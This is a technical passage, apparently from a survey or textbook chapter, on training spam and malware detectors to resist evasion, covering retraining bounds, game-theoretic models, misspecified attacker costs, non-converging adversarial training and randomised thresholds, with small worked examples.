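For most detectors, nobody knows how to efficiently compute the best evasion. Li and colleagues use a local search that picks a feature at random, changes it in the way that most helps the evader, and repeats until the improvement is negligible. Because the search can get stuck in a local optimum, they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

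They then replace the exact bound with a probabilistic one. Suppose there are B malicious inputs and the search misses the best attack on each with probability q. With probability at least 1 − p, the optimal adversarial risk, measured with zero-one loss, is at most the retraining objective plus

Bq + (√(L² + 8BqL) + L)/2, where L = log(1/p)

With 1,000 malicious inputs and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 19 errors if the search has a 1% chance of missing the best attack, and about 236 if the chance is 20%. A designer would learn little from the bound in the second case.

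Li and colleagues found that, for several types of detector, q fell quickly towards zero as they added starting points. But q measures only how well the search solves the evader's problem as the designer has written it. Even if q is zero, the guarantee doesn't cover an evader who has different costs or can make changes that the features don't represent.

### How the trained detectors compared

Li and Vorobeychik compared the exact method with four alternatives: the L∞-penalised support vector machine mentioned earlier, a standard support vector machine, and the Stackelberg prediction game with a linear loss and with a logistic loss. They tested the methods on the Enron emails, the linguistics mailing list, 4,601 emails from a public repository and images of handwritten digits. Against cost-minimising evaders with a limited budget, the exact method did significantly better than all four. Naive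 Bayes and neural networks gave results similar to those of the standard support vector machine.

The comparison favours the exact method in one respect, because only its detectors had trained against the kind of evader they faced. The prediction games also had to work with binary features, which Brückner and Scheffer had not designed them for. The result is good evidence that modelling the evader helps when the model is right. It would be useful to test the L∞ detector with its threshold lowered to suit the same budget, because in the four-point example that adjustment alone gave the same decisions as training against the evaders.

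Li and colleagues compared retraining with the exact method on 30 Enron features, using the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious messages that the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Retraining nearly matched the exact method, and the two were closest when the evader's objective put more than a very small penalty on changes. Both were much more robust than a standard support vector machine, and retraining was far faster than the exact method.

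They then tested retraining alone on 2,000 word frequencies from the Enron emails and on the 784 pixels of the digit images. The evader traded a lower score against the cost

exp(λ√(1 + ‖x′ − x‖²))

where λ is now the evader's sensitivity to cost. With λ = 1, moving a distance of 1 adds about 1.4 to the cost, and moving a distance of 3 adds about 21. As λ fell, logistic regression and support vector machines became much worse at resisting attack, and neural networks with three hidden layers somewhat worse. After retraining, the performance of all three hardly depended on λ. When nobody attacked, the retrained detectors were never significantly worse than the originals and were sometimes better.

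In these tests, the neural network was the most robust of the three detectors before retraining when the features were continuous, but less robust than the simpler detectors when they were binary. The task, the data and the evader's modelled aim were the same in both cases, so designers should be cautious about general rules for which detector is most robust.

### Training against the wrong evader

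Every method so far needs a model of the attacker, and the model may be wrong. Li and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong model by retraining a detector against evaders with the exponential cost above, then attacking it with evaders that had different costs. In one test the attacking evader's cost was based on squared distance, and in the other it could replace a feature with an equivalent one at no cost. The retrained detector still resisted both attacks. Both tests used the Enron data with binary features.

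Li and colleagues also used data from an earlier experiment in which participants edited ten spam and phishing emails to try to get them past a support vector machine. Researchers had built a statistical model of these edits, and Li and colleagues retrained a detector on the model's output. The retrained detector was considerably more robust to the emails the participants had actually written. The participants were also much less successful than the simulated attacks, and Li and colleagues conclude that automated attacks probably overstate the risk in many settings. However, ten emails are a small sample, and volunteers may have less skill and less to gain than professional spammers.

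Theoretical results are more pessimistic. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) studies a designer who must commit to a single classifier without seeing how people respond. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, even a small error in the estimated cost can reduce accuracy to a trivial level in the worst case.

The four-point example has this problem too. The detector that nearly minimises the adversarial risk has its threshold just below −0.5, which is the furthest an evader at +1 can reach. If 100 spammers at +1 have a true budget of 1.51 instead of 1.5, a threshold at −0.505 stops none of them. The retrained detector's threshold of −0.75 stops all of them up to a budget of 1.75. The old responses that make the retraining bound loose also provide a safety margin, which may help explain why retraining tolerated a wrong cost in the experiments.

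The theorem describes the worst case, so a small error need not cause such a collapse. On most data, the inputs are spread out enough that a slightly higher budget lets through only a few more attacks. The paper proposes choosing the classifier with the lowest risk under the worst cost in a stated set, and gives efficient algorithms that provably converge to this solution. This is robust optimisation again, but the uncertainty is now about the evader's costs, and the modelled evader still wants only to pass.

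A set of possible costs helps only if it includes something close to the real one. In the tests by Li and colleagues, both the assumed and the actual evader changed lists of features. Berger and colleagues note that game-based defences and iterative retraining share this limitation. Based on their Android attacks, they say that feature-space attacks "hardly constitute a proxy" for attacks on real programs.

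### When the evader has several best responses

The retraining proof requires each evader to have a single best response, but ties are not unusual and can affect the loss. With w = 2 and b = 1, the threshold is at −0.5. If passing is worth 1.5 to an evader at +1 and each unit of movement costs 1, passing and staying are equally good for the evader. The hinge loss is 0 if the evader stays, because the message scores 3, and 1 if the evader passes.

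An optimistic designer assumes that the evader breaks the tie in the detector's favour, and so keeps this threshold. A pessimistic designer assumes the opposite and lowers the threshold a little further. Pessimistic bilevel optimisation makes the pessimistic assumption throughout; "bilevel" means that the designer's problem contains the evader's problem. The evader still pursues its own aim, and harms the detector as much as possible only when choosing among responses that serve that aim equally well. This is much less cautious than assuming an attacker who always maximises the loss.

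*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) extends this approach from classifiers to models that predict a number. In regression, an adversary may want to push the prediction towards a particular value rather than across a threshold. A borrower, for instance, might want to appear less risky and would gain nothing from appearing riskier. The formulation does not require the adversary's problem to be convex or to have only one solution, both of which many earlier methods assumed.

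Pessimism about ties does not protect against a wrong budget. If the pessimistic designer in the example above sets the threshold at −0.501, an evader who values passing at 1.51 will still get through. The designer would need to combine pessimism with a margin or with a set of possible costs.

### Alternating training without a memory

Standard adversarial training also alternates between attacking the current model and improving it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training*, by Balcan and colleagues, analyses this as a zero-sum game in which the two sides take turns playing their best response. They prove that the alternation may never converge, even when the classifier is linear and the game has a unique and robust equilibrium.

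The two inner inputs of the running example, the malicious one at +1 and the benign one at −1, are enough to show how this happens. Both can move by up to 1.5, and the detector has no bias term. Each round of training uses only the latest attack and picks the smallest weight that gives both altered inputs a margin of 1.

| Current weight | Malicious input moves to | Benign input moves to | Next weight |
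|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| −2 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |

From then on the weight alternates between −2 and 0.4. Each detector classifies both inputs correctly under the attack it was just trained against, then gets both wrong after the next attack. At equilibrium the weight is zero, so the detector ignores the feature, but the alternation never reaches that point.

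Li and Vorobeychik's retraining method avoids this cycle because it keeps the earlier attacks. After two rounds, the training data would include the malicious input at both −0.5 and 2.5, so a detector that handled only the latest attack would no longer do well. Practical adversarial training is less extreme than the example because it changes the weights slightly at each step instead of fitting each attack completely. But a training loss that falls after every attack is not evidence that training is approaching a robust detector.

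### Evaders who want one kind of mistake

The designer has another reason to model what the attacker wants when a scanner has several classes. Li and Vorobeychik extend their framework to this case by naming a set of malicious classes and a set of target classes. An evader starts in a malicious class and succeeds only by reaching a target class. Li and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, with 1 and 4 as the malicious classes and 2 and 7 as the targets. Retrained support vector machines and neural networks were almost perfectly accurate under these attacks.

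This model is narrower than the one Robey and colleagues use, where the attacker accepts any wrong class. In the earlier example with spyware, benign files and ransomware, the spyware file was 0.71 from the boundary with each of the other classes. Subtracting 0.5 from the benign score everywhere moves the benign boundary to a distance of 1.06 and leaves the ransomware boundary at 0.71. An attacker with a budget of 0.8 can still push the file into the ransomware class, so the change does not reduce the error rate under an attacker who accepts any wrong class. But an attacker who needs the file classified as benign could succeed with that budget before the change and cannot after it.

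The designer may know only roughly what attackers want, so Ehrenberg and colleagues train against a set of possible incentives. Each incentive specifies which wrong answers would benefit the attacker, and training minimises the loss under the worst incentive in the set. Excluding incentives that no real attacker has makes the problem easier than ordinary adversarial training, so the detector can give up less accuracy. The researchers found that even limited knowledge of incentives can help, although how much depended on how the incentives related to the structure of the task.

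The designer risks ruling out an incentive that someone has. For example, a competitor might want a company's legitimate newsletters to go to spam, and a filter trained on the assumption that benign inputs never move would be unprepared for that.

### Randomised detectors

An evader who knows the exact threshold can make the smallest change that passes. A defender can take away this advantage by choosing the detector's threshold at random, as in the game of Dritsoula and colleagues.

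Suppose the evader starts at +1, gains 2 by passing and loses 1 for each unit it moves. Against any fixed threshold above −1, it does better by moving to the threshold than by staying put. A threshold just below −1 removes that incentive, but the detector then always flags the benign input at −1. Now suppose the detector uses a threshold of −1.01 for 55% of messages and 0 for the rest. If the evader moves to 0, it loses 1 and passes 45% of the time, for an average payoff of −0.1. If it moves to −1.01, it always passes, but it loses 2.01 to gain 2. The evader therefore does best by staying at +1, where both thresholds catch it, and the detector flags the benign input 55% of the time instead of always.

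The calculation assumes that the evader disguises each message separately. A spammer who writes one disguised text and sends a thousand copies does that work only once, and about 450 copies get through. Randomising also fails if the detector keeps the same threshold long enough for the evader to find it with test messages.

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* lets both the detector and the attacker randomise their strategies, and considers support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels. In a case study with two features, attackers could no longer evade the resulting detector just by making a malicious sample different from known malicious ones. They had to imitate legitimate examples more closely, which is usually harder. The argument for randomising is that it allows less pessimistic assumptions about the attacker than games with fixed strategies do,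 which should give a better trade-off between robustness and false alarms. A two-feature example can illustrate this argument, but it is not strong evidence about filters with thousands of features.

Randomising also raises practical problems, since two identical messages can receive different treatment. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, by Li and Vorobeychik, separates learning what attackers prefer to send from deciding what to do with each message. After the learning step, an optimisation chooses how often to act on each kind of message, accounting for evasion and for operational constraints such as the number of alerts that staff can investigate. If the evaders' budget or the number of staff changed, the designer would then have to redo only the optimisation, without retraining the model.
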